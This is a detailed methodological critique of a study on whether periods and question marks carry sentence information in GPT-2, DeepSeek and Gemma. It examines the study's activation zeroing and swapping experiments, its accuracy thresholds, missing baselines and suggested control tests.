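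The three accuracy curves therefore come from interventions that are defined the same way but have different effects. If punctuation is sufficient in more layers of GPT-2 than of Gemma, GPT-2 may store more at its punctuation marks, or its heads may give $\bar k$ such low scores that the kept tokens lose little attention, while in Gemma every zeroed word takes a fixed share of attention. Repeating the sufficiency test with a mask would distinguish these explanations. For GPT-2, a researcher can also calculate $\bar k$ from the weights and check its scores directly.

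### Refilling

After an activation is zeroed, attention and the MLP in the next layer add their updates to the zero vector, and the position can hold information again. Later layers can so rebuild the activation using information from other token positions. This refilling affects the necessity and sufficiency tests differently.

Suppose that a researcher zeroes the three boundary tokens in layer 5 of a model without biases. The question mark enters layer 6 as a zero vector, so its query is also zero and every visible token gets the same score. As Gong points out, attention then returns the plain average of the visible values. Each of the thirteen positions has a weight of 1/13, so the question mark receives some information about the fact, the rule and the question from the ten words. By layer 7 its vector is no longer zero, and it can form a more selective query that attends more to "tall"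 and "round". In GPT-2, LayerNorm turns the zero vector into a fixed query instead, but the question mark can still begin to collect information immediately. It has six layers left, 6 to 11, to rebuild the answer.

If accuracy stays high, the words still had enough information in layer 5 and the remaining layers could use it, though the intact model may still have relied on the boundary tokens. If accuracy falls, the remaining layers did not recover what they needed. "Necessary at layer 5" therefore means "not rebuilt after layer 5", even if the boundary tokens did not have the only copy. For example, the word "tall" might still contain the fact, but if the heads that normally collect it are all in layers 1 to 4, layers 6 to 11 will not retrieve it.

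The effect of zeroing at each layer also depends on how many layers remain to rebuild the erased information. After zeroing in layer 10 of GPT-2, only one attention step remains, and after layer 11 none does. The read-out position will therefore tend to look more necessary in later layers, even if the amount of information there hasn't changed since the middle of the network. An ordinary period tends to look less necessary in later layers, because erasing it has no effect once later tokens have collected its information.

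In the sufficiency test, the zeroed words can refill only from the boundary tokens. "Harry", "is" and "tall" come before the first period, so the causal mask leaves them no kept token to read from. In a model without biases, their vectors stay zero but still receive attention in every later layer. In GPT-2, which has biases, they fill with constants. The words of the second sentence can read from the first period, and the words of the question can read from both periods. Apart from the number and placement of the tokens, all the information the model has about the input after layer $\ell$ comes from the boundary tokens, even if it passes through a word before reaching the answer. Refilling therefore doesn't invalidate a positive result.

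Because of the causal mask, neither of the two periods can contain any information about the question, so a test that keeps only the periods should score little better than guessing in every layer. If it scores well, either the prompts differ from the Harry example, perhaps because a period follows the question, or the code is keeping a token that it should zero.

A researcher can estimate how much refilling contributes by zeroing the same tokens in layer $\ell$ and every later layer. Suppose zeroing the periods in layer 5 alone leaves accuracy at 90%, but zeroing them in layers 5 to 11 lowers it to 50%. The later layers then probably refill the periods and read from them again, although repeated zeroing also disrupts the model more. This test is useless for the read-out position, because zeroing that position in the last layer always produces the fixed answer.

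Changing the attention step alone would not keep a zeroed token at zero, because normalisation and MLPs with biases can turn a zero vector into a non-zero one. Gong designed a version of attention in which a zero vector takes no share of the attention and receives no update, and tested it in a two-block network. The token stayed at zero only when Gong modified the other parts of the network too.

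### Why the thresholds come first

Because "necessary" and "sufficient" are yes-or-no labels, applying them requires a cutoff for accuracy after zeroing. Chauhan and colleagues call accuracy "high" or "dramatically low" but state no cutoff for either. Suppose a model scores 78%, 84%, 88%, 93% and 96% when only the boundary tokens remain in layers 7 to 11, respectively. The boundary tokens are sufficient in five layers if the cutoff is 75%, in three if it is 85%, and in two if it is 90%. A researcher who chooses the cutoff after seeing these scores could easily pick the one that gives the clearest story, without meaning to mislead anyone.

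Raw accuracy is also a poor basis for a cutoff shared by several models, because their normal accuracies and fixed-answer baselines differ. One remedy is to measure how much of the model's advantage over the baseline survives:

$$R_\ell(K) = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_\ell(K) - s_\ell}{A - s_\ell},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy without intervention and $s_\ell$ is the accuracy with every position zeroed in layer $\ell$. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model does no better than with an empty layer. Before running the tests, the researcher might decide to call $S$ sufficient if $R_\ell(S)$ is at least 0.9 and necessary if $R_\ell(T \setminus S)$ is at most 0.1. With $A$ = 96% and $s_\ell$ = 33%, these limits correspond to accuracies of 89.7% and 39.3%.

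The gap between the limits is deliberately wide. If accuracy falls from 96% to 60% when the boundary tokens' activations are zeroed, the model has lost more than half of its advantage but kept a good part of it. Calling the tokens "partly necessary" is more accurate than forcing this result into one of the four outcomes. Breaking accuracy down by question depth may explain the partial loss.

The number of prompts matters when a layer's accuracy is near the cutoff. With 200 prompts, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so layers at 88% and 92% may not really differ. A count such as "five of twelve layers" can change by one or two from sampling error alone. Publishing each layer's accuracy and margin of error lets readers apply a different cutoff and see whether the count holds.

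## What zeroing found in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

In GPT-2 small, periods and question marks passed both zeroing tests in layers 7 to 11, the last five of twelve. Accuracy stayed high when Chauhan and colleagues kept only these tokens and zeroed all the others, and it was "dramatically low" when they zeroed these tokens and kept the rest. They plot the accuracies as curves without a table of values, and their text describes them only as high or low.

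For GPT-2, they also tested the periods and the question mark separately. The table shows what they report for each layer. A dash means they name neither property.

| Layers | Periods alone | Question mark alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | necessary, not sufficient | – | – |
| 4 | necessary, not sufficient | necessary and sufficient | – |
| 5–6 | – | – | – |
| 7 | sufficient | necessary and sufficient | necessary and sufficient |
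| 8–11 | – | necessary and sufficient | necessary and sufficient |

### The five layers belong to the question mark

In layers 7 to 11, the question mark passes both tests on its own. Zeroing the periods there apparently does little harm, and keeping them without the question mark preserves accuracy only in layer 7. The count of five layers is therefore due to the question mark, and Chauhan and colleagues would have found at least as many layers if they had left the periods out of the set.

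The layer 11 result probably shows only where GPT-2 reads its answer, so layers 7 to 10 still need explaining. Sufficiency in these four layers indicates when the question mark has the information it needs. If the question mark alone is enough in layer 7, it has received everything it needs from the passage by the end of that layer. GPT-2 may still have to compute the answer in layers 8 to 11, but it needs nothing more from the passage. The score would be the same whether the information came through the periods or directly from words such as "tall" and "round".

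Necessity is less informative at layers 7 to 10. The model has at most four attention steps left to refill the question mark, and it would have to use them to repeat work that the first eight layers normally do. Almost any token at the read-out position would probably look necessary this late, including a neutral word placed after the question. Chauhan and colleagues do not report such a control, so the results at these layers don't show that the question mark matters because it is punctuation.

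### What the periods contribute in the early layers

Zeroing the periods lowers accuracy in layers 0 to 4. Chauhan and colleagues take this as a sign that periods contain important information there, and propose that a sentence's content moves to its period in the first few layers. If so, zeroing should lower accuracy more with each layer. It should have little effect at the end of layer 0, when a period has had only one attention step to collect information, and more by the end of layer 4, when it has had five. Chauhan and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it.

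If accuracy is already low in layer 0, the periods must supply something from the start, and the obvious candidate is the sentence boundary. Zeroing in layer 0 erases the period's embedding, which identifies the token as a period. The eleven remaining layers can collect "Harry" and "tall" again from the words, but they may no longer have a reliable sign that the sentence ended there, and GPT-2 might fail to separate the fact from the rule. To distinguish marking a boundary from storing information, a researcher could replace each period's activation with the average activation of periods in other prompts, which still marks a boundary but contains nothing about this particular sentence. If accuracy recovered in layer 0 but not in layer 4, the periods would be marking boundaries at first and storing information about the sentence later.

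Another useful comparison would be to zero an equal number of ordinary words. Chauhan and colleagues zeroed only punctuation, which they list as a limitation of their study. In a passage of twelve sentences, their test zeroes twelve periods. Zeroing twelve instances of "is" might do just as much damage in the first five layers, in which case periods would not be special.

Zeroing the periods in the output of layer 4 lowers accuracy, but zeroing them in the output of layer 5 apparently does not. Since each layer reads the output of the one before it, layer 5 would be the last layer whose heads need to read the periods. This fits the swapping experiments, in which replacing the first period's activation had its largest effect in layer 4.

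### Does information pass from the periods to the question mark in layer 7?

Chauhan and colleagues hypothesise that information can be "transferred" later, in layer 7, from the periods to the question mark. In that layer, accuracy is high whether they keep only the periods or only the question mark. After layer 7, keeping only the question mark is sufficient, but keeping only the periods is not.

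The intact model would not need a transfer after layer 7, because the question mark is already sufficient by the end of that layer. In the run that keeps only the periods, however, the question mark enters layer 8 as a zero vector, so anything it receives from the periods must arrive in layer 8 or later. At most, this run shows that later layers can refill the question mark from the periods when all the other tokens are empty. Accuracy is low when only the question mark is zeroed in layer 7 and the periods and words are intact, so later layers don't refill it under these more normal conditions.

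The high score for the periods alone is hard to explain. If the question comes last, the causal mask keeps information about it out of the passage's periods. Suppose a researcher asks "Is Harry round?" and "Is Harry short?" after the same passage and keeps only the periods in layer 7. Zeroing everything else leaves identical activations for both prompts, so GPT-2 must give the same answer to both, although the correct answers are "True" and "Unknown". If the correct answers to ten such questions about a passage were four True, three False and three Unknown, accuracy could not exceed 40%.

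A coding error that left the question mark in place would produce a high score, but it would also do so in layers 8 to 11. Perhaps the test set lets a model guess the label from the passage alone, for example because most passages come with a single question. Or the prompts may contain a period after the words of the question. RuleTaker's original items are statements, such as "Harry is round.", and converting one into a question could leave its period before the question mark.

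A period in that position could draw on nearly the whole prompt. It would also explain why the periods are sufficient in only one layer, if GPT-2 finished collecting information at that period in layer 7 and copied it to the question mark in layer 8. But the period would be right next to the read-out token, so its sufficiency would not be evidence that periods summarise the passage's sentences. Inspecting one tokenised prompt would show whether there is a period in that position.

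A more direct test of the hypothesis would leave all activations in place and block only the question mark's attention to the periods, one layer at a time. A drop in accuracy from blocking it at layer 7 would support the transfer that Chauhan and colleagues propose, while a drop from blocking it at layer 5 would support the earlier timing that the necessity tests suggest.

### How extra tokens can break a sufficient set

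GPT-2 answered well when it had only the question mark in layer 4. But its accuracy was low when Chauhan and colleagues zeroed the periods in that layer and left the question mark and all the words in place. These results contradict each other if "necessary" and "sufficient" have their ordinary meanings, because the periods can't be necessary if the question mark is sufficient.

Chauhan and colleagues explain this by proposing that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test it, they kept the question mark, zeroed the periods, and kept one in 15, one in 5, one in 2, or four in 5 of the remaining tokens. Accuracy was high when they kept only a few extra tokens and fell as they kept more. They described the decline as gradual in August 2025 but dropped that word from the published version.

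The experiment supports the idea that the extra tokens contribute to the failure, but dilution alone can't explain it. The intact model has all the words too and is right 96% of the time, so the words do harm only when the periods are missing. Zeroing words in GPT-2 changes how many positions contain real content, but the same number still compete for attention, because a zeroed word still has a key and can attract attention.

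Zeroing the periods may change which tokens the attention heads attend to. Suppose a head at the question mark normally gives each of two periods a score of 4, the question mark itself 2, and each of ten words 0. The words then receive 8% of its attention. If zeroing lowers the periods' scores to −2, the words' share rises to 57%. The question mark would then take in far more information from the words than it normally does. If the researcher zeroes the words as well, they can contribute only a constant.

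The words may also supply evidence for a wrong answer. Suppose the vector at the question mark already favours "True" by the end of layer 4, and later layers attend to the passage again. With the periods erased, those layers might pick up the fact about Harry but not the rule, and change the answer to "Unknown". If every other token is zero, they pick up nothing that conflicts with "True". Counting the wrong answers by label would help to test this, since a surplus of "Unknown" would suggest that the missing evidence had affected later layers.

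Layer 7 shows a similar conflict, this time with the periods as the sufficient set:

| Tokens kept | Accuracy in layer 4 | Accuracy in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark only | high | high |
| Periods only | not high | high |
| Question mark and all words | low | – |
| Periods and all words | low | low |

In layer 7, keeping only the periods is enough, but keeping the periods and all the words is not. Layer 4 may be another such case. Chauhan and colleagues list only layers 7 to 11 as those where the periods and question mark together are sufficient, although the question mark alone is sufficient in layer 4. Either keeping the periods as well lowers accuracy there, or they overlooked this layer in their summary.

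Sufficiency in logic is monotone, meaning that adding something to a sufficient condition leaves it sufficient. For the zeroing tests, this would require

$$K \subseteq K' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Acc}_\ell(K') \ge \mathrm{Acc}_\ell(K),$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are two sets of kept tokens. The GPT-2 results violate this in layer 4 and again in layer 7. Information does obey such a rule: a larger set of activations contains at least as much information about the answer as a smaller one, because an ideal reader could ignore the additions. But GPT-2's later layers are not an ideal reader. They apply fixed weights to whatever they receive, and they can't set aside tokens that lead them to the wrong answer.

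Chauhan and colleagues conclude that in layers 7 to 11 the periods and question mark "contain all information that is needed to answer the question". A high score shows that these activations contain enough for the later layers to answer most of the questions, but not necessarily that they contain everything needed. The score may be "high" but still some way below 96%, and the weights or the layout of the prompt may supply clues. Intact activations also don't guarantee a correct answer, since in layer 4 the question mark is intact in both runs and one of them fails.

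A low score is even weaker evidence that information is absent. The question mark passes both tests in layer 4, is not reported to pass either in layers 5 and 6, and passes both again from layer 7 on. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the question mark probably still held the information in layers 5 and 6. Perhaps layer 5 begins a second round of reading that layers 6 and 7 complete, and interrupting that round halfway does more harm than preventing it.

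### DeepSeek

In DeepSeek, the periods and question mark together were sufficient in the first and last layers but necessary only in the first. The first-layer result is surprising because each token has had only one attention step by the end of that layer. If punctuation is sufficient at that point, this one step must have moved the facts, the rules and the question to the boundary tokens in a form that later layers can use.

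Blending the words in each sentence without regard to order would not be enough, because "Tall people are round" and "Round people are tall" contain the same words. Some attention heads would have to preserve word order, perhaps by attending to tokens at particular distances, which rotary position embeddings make possible. A researcher could check this by reversing the rules in some prompts and testing whether the answers change accordingly when only the punctuation remains.

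The boundary tokens then stop being sufficient in layer 1 and become sufficient again only at the end. They may still hold the information in layer 1, because they keep most of what they had in layer 0 unless the layer cancels it. The necessity result in the first layer is ambiguous, as it was in GPT-2, because zeroing punctuation that early also removes the signs of where sentences end.

The last-layer result conflicts with a single read-out position only if the tests covered the whole model. The plots by Chauhan and colleagues suggest that they did not, because the horizontal axis has labels for odd-numbered layers up to 21 but not for 23, the last layer of a 24-layer model.

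Two attention steps would then follow the "last" layer. After the question mark was zeroed, those steps could restore the answer from the question's final word, which has access to the entire passage and nearly all of the question. Punctuation would be sufficient but not necessary, because the model would have a second copy of the answer information. The model might still read out the answer at a single position. A test in layer 23 would settle whether this happens.

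### Gemma, and which Gemma it was

Punctuation in Gemma was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but not necessary in any of them. The gaps at layers 13, 14 and 16 are odd, because a boundary token in layer 13 still has nearly all the information it had in layer 12. Accuracy may have been close to the level Chauhan and colleagues counted as high, so that small differences decided which layers passed. They don't state a cutoff, so readers can't tell how much weight to give the three layers that passed.

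Chauhan and colleagues tested Gemma, but it is unclear which generation they used, and the doubt concerns more than the number of layers. Google DeepMind documented the two generations in *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024).

| | Chauhan and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | results up to layer 17 | 18 (0–17) | 26 (0–25) |
| Normalisation | before each step | before each step | before and after each step |
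| Attention | multi-head | multi-query | grouped-query |
| Context window | 8k tokens | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Pretraining | distillation | next-token prediction | distillation |

In multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set, and in grouped-query attention, each small group of heads shares a set. The entry "multi-head" therefore matches neither model. The layer range and normalisation position fit the first generation, but distillation fits only the second.

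If the model was the first-generation Gemma, layer 17 was its last, and the result raises the same problem as DeepSeek's last layer. Punctuation there was sufficient but not necessary, which should be impossible if the answer is read from a single position. This may be because the fixed answer was correct quite often. Gemma scored 45% before fine-tuning, perhaps by giving the same answer nearly every time, and a drop from 96% to about 45% might not have counted as "low".

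If the model was Gemma 2, it had eight more layers after layer 17, which removes the contradiction. But then the finding that no layer passes both tests covers only 18 of its 26 layers. If Gemma 2 takes its answer from the question mark, its last layer would have to pass both tests, so the finding could not hold for the whole model.

Gemma 2 also alternates between layers that attend to the whole context and layers restricted to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens. A RuleTaker prompt is far shorter than the window, so both kinds of layer can attend to all of it, and the restriction doesn't explain the irregular results.

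The second normalisation in Gemma 2 matters more for these tests. A zeroed token has a zero key and a zero value in both generations, so it shrinks the updates that other tokens receive. In Gemma 2, the model then normalises the combined output of the attention heads before adding it to the residual stream. Apart from the tiny constant in the formula, RMSNorm gives the same result for a vector $u$ and a smaller copy of it:

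$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha u) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(u) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0.$$

This step fully restores the size of the output if the zeroed words shrink every head's output by the same factor. Otherwise, it restores the overall size but not the balance among the heads. The sufficiency test could therefore be milder in Gemma 2 than in the first Gemma, so a comparison with GPT-2 depends on which Gemma model produced the curves.

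### Why the three models might differ

Chauhan and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences, which they call speculative. Smaller models with shorter context windows, such as GPT-2, may compress information early and gather it at punctuation, while DeepSeek and Gemma spread it over more tokens. They also mention normalisation and training objectives as possible reasons, and suggest that distillation may explain Gemma's insensitivity to swaps at the first period.

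Differences in context window don't explain the results well. Chauhan and colleagues rank GPT-2's window as the smallest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's, but their table lists 1k tokens for GPT-2, 16k for DeepSeek and 8k for Gemma. DeepSeek therefore has the longest window but the intermediate result. A RuleTaker prompt of a few hundred tokens fits into all three windows, so a short window could matter only by affecting what GPT-2 learned in training.

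The larger models pass both tests in a smaller share of their layers. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, passes in 42% of its layers, DeepSeek, with 1.3 billion, passes in about 4%, and Gemma, with 2 billion, passes in none. With only three models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Any property that ranks the models without ties has a one-in-three chance of matching the order of the results, either directly or in reverse, and the models differ in so many ways that we would expect several properties to match by chance.

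Normalisation is a weaker explanation for the models' different results than the comparison table suggests, because all three models normalise before each step. The effect of a zero vector does differ between them, and this can change the test's outcome even if all three store information in the same places.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. At each position, the training described in *Gemma 2* minimises

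$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log s_i,$$

where $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $i$ after the same preceding text. This loss compares only outputs. It neither rewards nor penalises storing information at a period, so any effect on punctuation would have to be indirect. And if the tested model was the first-generation Gemma, whose small version Google DeepMind trained on next-token prediction, distillation can't be the explanation at all.

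A fair test would need two models that differ only in whether they were distilled. Google DeepMind trained a pair that comes close. Both have 2 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, one from scratch and the other by distillation from a 7-billion-parameter model. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3. Fine-tuning both on RuleTaker and repeating the zeroing tests would show whether distillation changes the role of punctuation. Google DeepMind also compared two 9-billion-parameter models that differed in whether their heads shared keys and values. Running the same tests on those models would show whether the type of attention changes that role.

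Results from three models can still be evidence against a general claim. GPT-2 and Gemma both reached 96% accuracy after fine-tuning, but punctuation passed both tests in five layers of GPT-2 and in none of the tested layers of Gemma. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't seem to require concentrating information at punctuation, as GPT-2 appears to do. This conclusion assumes that the tests are equally sensitive in both models, which is doubtful because a zero vector affects the two models differently. Chauhan and Geiger's earlier finding about periods doesn't add a fourth model, because they also used GPT-2 small.

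To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher could compare GPT-2 small with its larger versions, which have the same tokenizer, context window and training objective. Fine-tuning each model several times would also be important. Chauhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for all three models, which is high for updating every weight of a pretrained model, and they report one accuracy per model. A second run of GPT-2 could reach 96% again but store its information differently. If the number of layers that pass both tests varied between, say, two and six from run to run, part of the gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek could be due to chance.

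## Swapping activations to test what a period carries

In a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Chauhan and Geiger took their finding about GPT-2's periods as further evidence that punctuation provides "summary points" for the preceding text. Zeroing a period's activations can't test whether the period carries such a summary, because it also erases the sign that a sentence has ended, and either loss could lower accuracy.

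An interchange intervention replaces the activation with one from another prompt. The periods after "Dave is nice" and "Ben is purple" both mark the end of a sentence, so swapping one activation for the other preserves the sentence boundary and changes only what differs between the two sentences. If the model then answers that Ben is purple, the new activation probably supplied that information.

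### The procedure

Chauhan and colleagues call the prompt they alter the base prompt and the one that supplies the new activation the override prompt.

1. Run the model on the override prompt and save the activation at the chosen token in layer $\ell$.
2. Run the model on the base prompt, followed by the question, up to the end of layer $\ell$.
3. Replace the activation at the matching token with the saved one:
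$$z^{(\ell)}_{\text{base},\,t} \leftarrow z^{(\ell)}_{\text{override},\,t}$$
4. Run the remaining layers and record the label with the highest logit.
5. Compare this label with the override answer, which is the answer expected if the swap succeeds.
6. Repeat for every pair of prompts and every layer.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two labels match. If $y_\ell^{(i)}$ is the model's answer for pair $i$ after a swap in layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^{(i)}$ is the override answer, then

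$$\mathrm{IIA}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_\ell^{(i)} = \hat y^{(i)}\big].$$

Researchers originally used IIA to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it, they change a variable in the algorithm, swap the activation that supposedly represents it in the network, and count how often the two outputs agree. An IIA of 1 means they always agree. Ordinary accuracy can't replace this test, because a network can be right on every normal input and still depart from the algorithm after a swap, as an example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows.

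Chauhan and colleagues define the override answer as the one the model would give "if it fully adopted the logic from the override prompt", rather than running an algorithm alongside the model to determine it. This definition is clear enough when the swapped token stands for a whole sentence, but ambiguous when they swap only part of a rule.

### Asking whether Ben is purple

In one example, the base prompt is "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool." The override prompt is "Ben is purple. Adam is cool. All happy are sad." The researcher replaces the activation at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", and asks the model, "Is Ben purple?"

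Without the swap, the correct answer is "Unknown", because the base prompt doesn't mention Ben. The swap leaves the words "Dave is nice" in place, so the new activation is the only thing in the passage that could contain information about Ben. An answer of "True" therefore suggests that later tokens obtained it from the period. (Chauhan and colleagues write that a correct answer shows a transfer of information from the base context, but they must mean the override context.)

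Swapping the first period gives the result that is easiest to interpret, because the causal mask means its new activation can depend only on "Ben is purple." Swapping the second period could transfer information from both sentences.

Some of the questions test only whether the base information is gone, not whether the override information has replaced it. In another example, the base prompt implies that the squirrel chases the rabbit, and the override prompt is about someone called Anne. The question is "Squirrel chase rabbit?", and the answer should change from "True" to "Unknown". But damaging the rule could also produce "Unknown", so a researcher learns little more from this question than from zeroing. Chauhan and colleagues do not report how many questions of each kind they used.

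### Results for sentences and periods

| Swapped tokens | GPT-2 | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, without its period | IIA starts high, then falls steeply | starts high, then falls steeply | starts high, then falls steeply |
| First period | peaks in layer 4 | just above 20%, about 60% in layer 4, then 20% again | negligible effect |

In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the effect of swapping the first period peaks as the effect of swapping the first sentence drops. Chauhan and colleagues propose that this happens because the period collects the words' information, after which swapping the period works and swapping the words no longer does.

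In GPT-2, this agrees with the zeroing tests, in which the periods mattered up to layer 4. In DeepSeek, punctuation was necessary only in the first layer, yet swapping the first period in layer 4 changed many answers. These results are compatible because the model can still get the facts from the words after zeroing, but only the period can supply a fact about Ben after the swap. DeepSeek may therefore be able to use its first period without needing it.

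Gemma's flat result for the period could mean that later layers don't read the sentence from the period, or that the swap failed for some technical reason. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks for such failures by also swapping activations between examples where an effect should appear. Gemma's first-sentence swap provides a similar check. Its IIA starts high, so swaps can transfer information in Gemma, and a technical failure doesn't explain the period's flat result.

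In the appendix, the second sentence and second period follow a similar pattern, but with a lower final IIA. Chauhan and colleagues also marked the end of the first sentence with a newline or an "END" token instead of a period, and they plot the resulting IIA for all three models without discussing it. If the curves had the same peak as the period's, the token's place at the end of the sentence would matter rather than its identity as a period. Swapping only the last word, "nice", would be an even more useful comparison, because that word can draw on the same sentence as the period.

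### Why a swap at the period stops working

We should expect IIA for the period to peak and then fall if later tokens read the stored information only once. Chauhan and colleagues instead thought that IIA might remain high if the period stored the sentence.

Suppose the first period collects information from its sentence in layers 0 to 4, and the question's tokens read it in layer 5. After a swap in layer 2, the period contains only what the override run had collected by then, and layers 3 and 4 add information from "Dave is nice". After a swap in layer 4, the period contains information from the complete override sentence, and layer 5 can carry it to the question. A swap in layer 8 also puts this information at the period, but the heads that read the period have already run, so the model still answers "Unknown".

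Swapping can stop working while the period still holds the information. Layers add to the residual stream, so a probe might still find "Dave is nice" at the period in layer 8 of the unaltered run. The IIA peak shows when later tokens can still use the information, not how long the period keeps it. In this example, the output doesn't change because the swap came too late. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which would be wrong here.

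The width of the peak also depends on how similar the prompts are. *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, a post about the larger GPT2-XL, reports that the average layer at which information moves to the last token varies with the type of prompt. Averaging over different prompts could therefore turn several narrow peaks into one wide one. In DeepSeek, IIA is high in only one layer, so the transfer would have to happen at the same point for most of the prompts on which the swap works. That is plausible for RuleTaker's templated sentences, but the result is striking enough that someone should repeat it with other data.

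The matching drop for the first sentence doesn't prove that the information went through the period, because the question's tokens could have taken it directly from the words in the same layers. Swapping the words afterwards would then fail too. To tell these routes apart, a researcher could swap the words and the period together in layer 4. If the period is the only route, the combined swap should succeed almost every time. If it often fails, later tokens have probably already taken information from the original sentence.

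### The missing no-swap baseline

To interpret an IIA of 20% or 40%, we need to know how often the model gives the override answer without any swap. Chauhan and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their last-layer results should reveal it. Only the read-out position matters there, so swapping the activation at any other position $t$ changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{last}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_{\text{no swap}}^{(i)} = \hat y^{(i)}\big] = b,$$

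where $b$ is the no-swap baseline. In GPT-2, the zeroing tests point to the question mark as the read-out position. The final value of each GPT-2 curve for a period, word or sentence in the passage should therefore be $b$ for that set of questions.

This baseline can differ from the 33% that a model would score by guessing among three labels, because without a swap the fine-tuned model answers the base prompt, usually correctly. Suppose the base and override prompts have the same answer in 20 of 100 pairs. A model that always answers the base prompt correctly then has an IIA of 20% without a swap. If the two answers differ in all 100 pairs, its IIA is 0%.

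A score below 33% can also reflect a systematic error. *Thinking Aloud* (2021) tested GPT-2 on a rule task with three possible answers and found that it favoured the answer that appeared most often in the "then" parts of the rules. When many irrelevant rules pointed to a wrong answer, GPT-2 did much worse than guessing.

For DeepSeek's first period, IIA is about 20% both before and after the peak, so the baseline is probably near 20%. The rise to 60% is then a gain of 40 percentage points. We can compare this with the largest possible gain:

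$$E_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{IIA}_\ell - b}{c - b},$$

where $c$ is the model's accuracy when the researcher rewrites the sentence in the prompt itself. If $c$ equals DeepSeek's normal accuracy of 93%, then $E_4$ = 40/73, or 55%. Swapping this one period would achieve a little over half the effect of rewriting the sentence. For GPT-2's first period, Chauhan and colleagues give the layer of the peak but not its height, so we can't calculate the same figure from their text.

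The baseline could also explain why the second sentence and second period have lower final IIA. If their curves reach the model's last layer, the final values reflect how often the base and override answers match, not how the model processes the second sentence.

A researcher can easily avoid this problem by keeping only pairs whose base and override answers differ and where the model answers both correctly without a swap. The baseline is then exactly 0%. The researcher can also count how often each of the three labels appears after the swap. If the expected change is from "Unknown" to "True", an answer of "False" shows that the swap affected the model without transferring the intended information.

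### If-then rules and "all" rules

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the activations at single words inside rules. In if-then rules, they chose the consequent, such as "happy" in "If Dave is nice then he is happy." In rules about all members of a category, they chose the predicate, such as "nice" in "All blue things are nice."

| | GPT-2 | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rule: IIA in the first layer | about 50% | about 30% | about 25% |
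| If-then rule: where IIA drops | by layer 6, to about 5% | around layer 4 | around layer 7 |
| "All" rule: lowest IIA | about 40% | about 40%, constant across layers | about 40%, constant across layers |

They conclude that the models finish processing an if-then rule early but return to an "all" rule in every layer. The last-layer results count against the second claim. In GPT-2's last layer, no later attention step can read the predicate, so the swap can't produce the IIA of about 40% or more found there. That score must be the no-swap baseline.

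The constant curves in DeepSeek and Gemma are also hard to reconcile with repeated reading. A swap in an early layer stays in the residual stream, so it should affect every later reading of the predicate, while a swap in a late layer can affect only the few readings left. IIA should therefore fall as the swap moves to later layers, unless the last reading alone decides the answer. A constant 40% would make more sense if the swap had no effect in any layer. IIA could then be 40% because these models usually answer "Unknown" and "Unknown" is the override answer in about 40% of the pairs.

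For the if-then rule in GPT-2, the final 5% is close to the model's normal error rate of 4%. This suggests that the base and override answers nearly always differed, which makes the fall from 50% meaningful. So the contrast between the two rule types may come largely from the questions, since one set has a baseline near 5% and the other near 40%.

The starting values for if-then rules are surprisingly low. A swap in layer 0 is nearly the same as replacing the word, so a model with 96% accuracy should give the override answer in far more than half of the cases. The way the answers were defined may be part of the problem. After a swap from "happy" to "great", the altered base prompt implies that Dave is great. But the override prompt is about Ram, so its answer to "Is Dave great?" is "Unknown". If the dataset used that answer, it would count a successful swap as a failure. Computing the expected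 answer with an explicit algorithm, using the new consequent, would avoid this ambiguity.

A successful swap might also reflect word matching. GPT-2 could answer "True" because "great" now appears at the end of a rule, without checking whether Dave meets the condition. In *Thinking Aloud*, replacing the rules' conditions with nonsense did not change GPT-2's performance. That model had no fine-tuning on the task, but the same check would be useful here. If the condition were "If Dave is tall" and the passage didn't imply that Dave was tall, the answer should stay "Unknown" after the swap.

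Chauhan and colleagues also replaced a layer's entire activation with another layer's, and found that layers were more interchangeable for "all" rules than for if-then rules. They suggest that if-then rules may be harder for the models. But layers would also look interchangeable if a model gave the same answer to most "all" questions regardless of the passage. These swaps replace activations at every token, so they can't show what information a period carries.

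### Control swaps

*RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models check steps in a solution, includes three controls that would work here. It replaces activations with their own recorded values, which should change nothing, and uses activations from unrelated problems. It also adds a random change of the same size as the real one. If $h$ is the base activation, $h'$ is the override activation and $g$ is a random vector, the replacement is

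$$\tilde h = h + \lVert h' - h\rVert \,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

For the question "Is Ben purple?", controls at the first period might look like this:

| New activation at the first period | Expected answer | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recorded activation | Unknown | an error in the code, if the unaltered model answers "Unknown" |
| Period after "Ben is purple" | True | the period doesn't carry the sentence, or the swap came at the wrong time |
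| Period after "Adam is purple" | Unknown | "True": the period carries the colour, but the model doesn't link it to a person |
| Period after "Ben is kind" | Unknown | "True": the name alone is enough |
| Random change of equal size | Unknown | "True": disruption alone can produce the answer |

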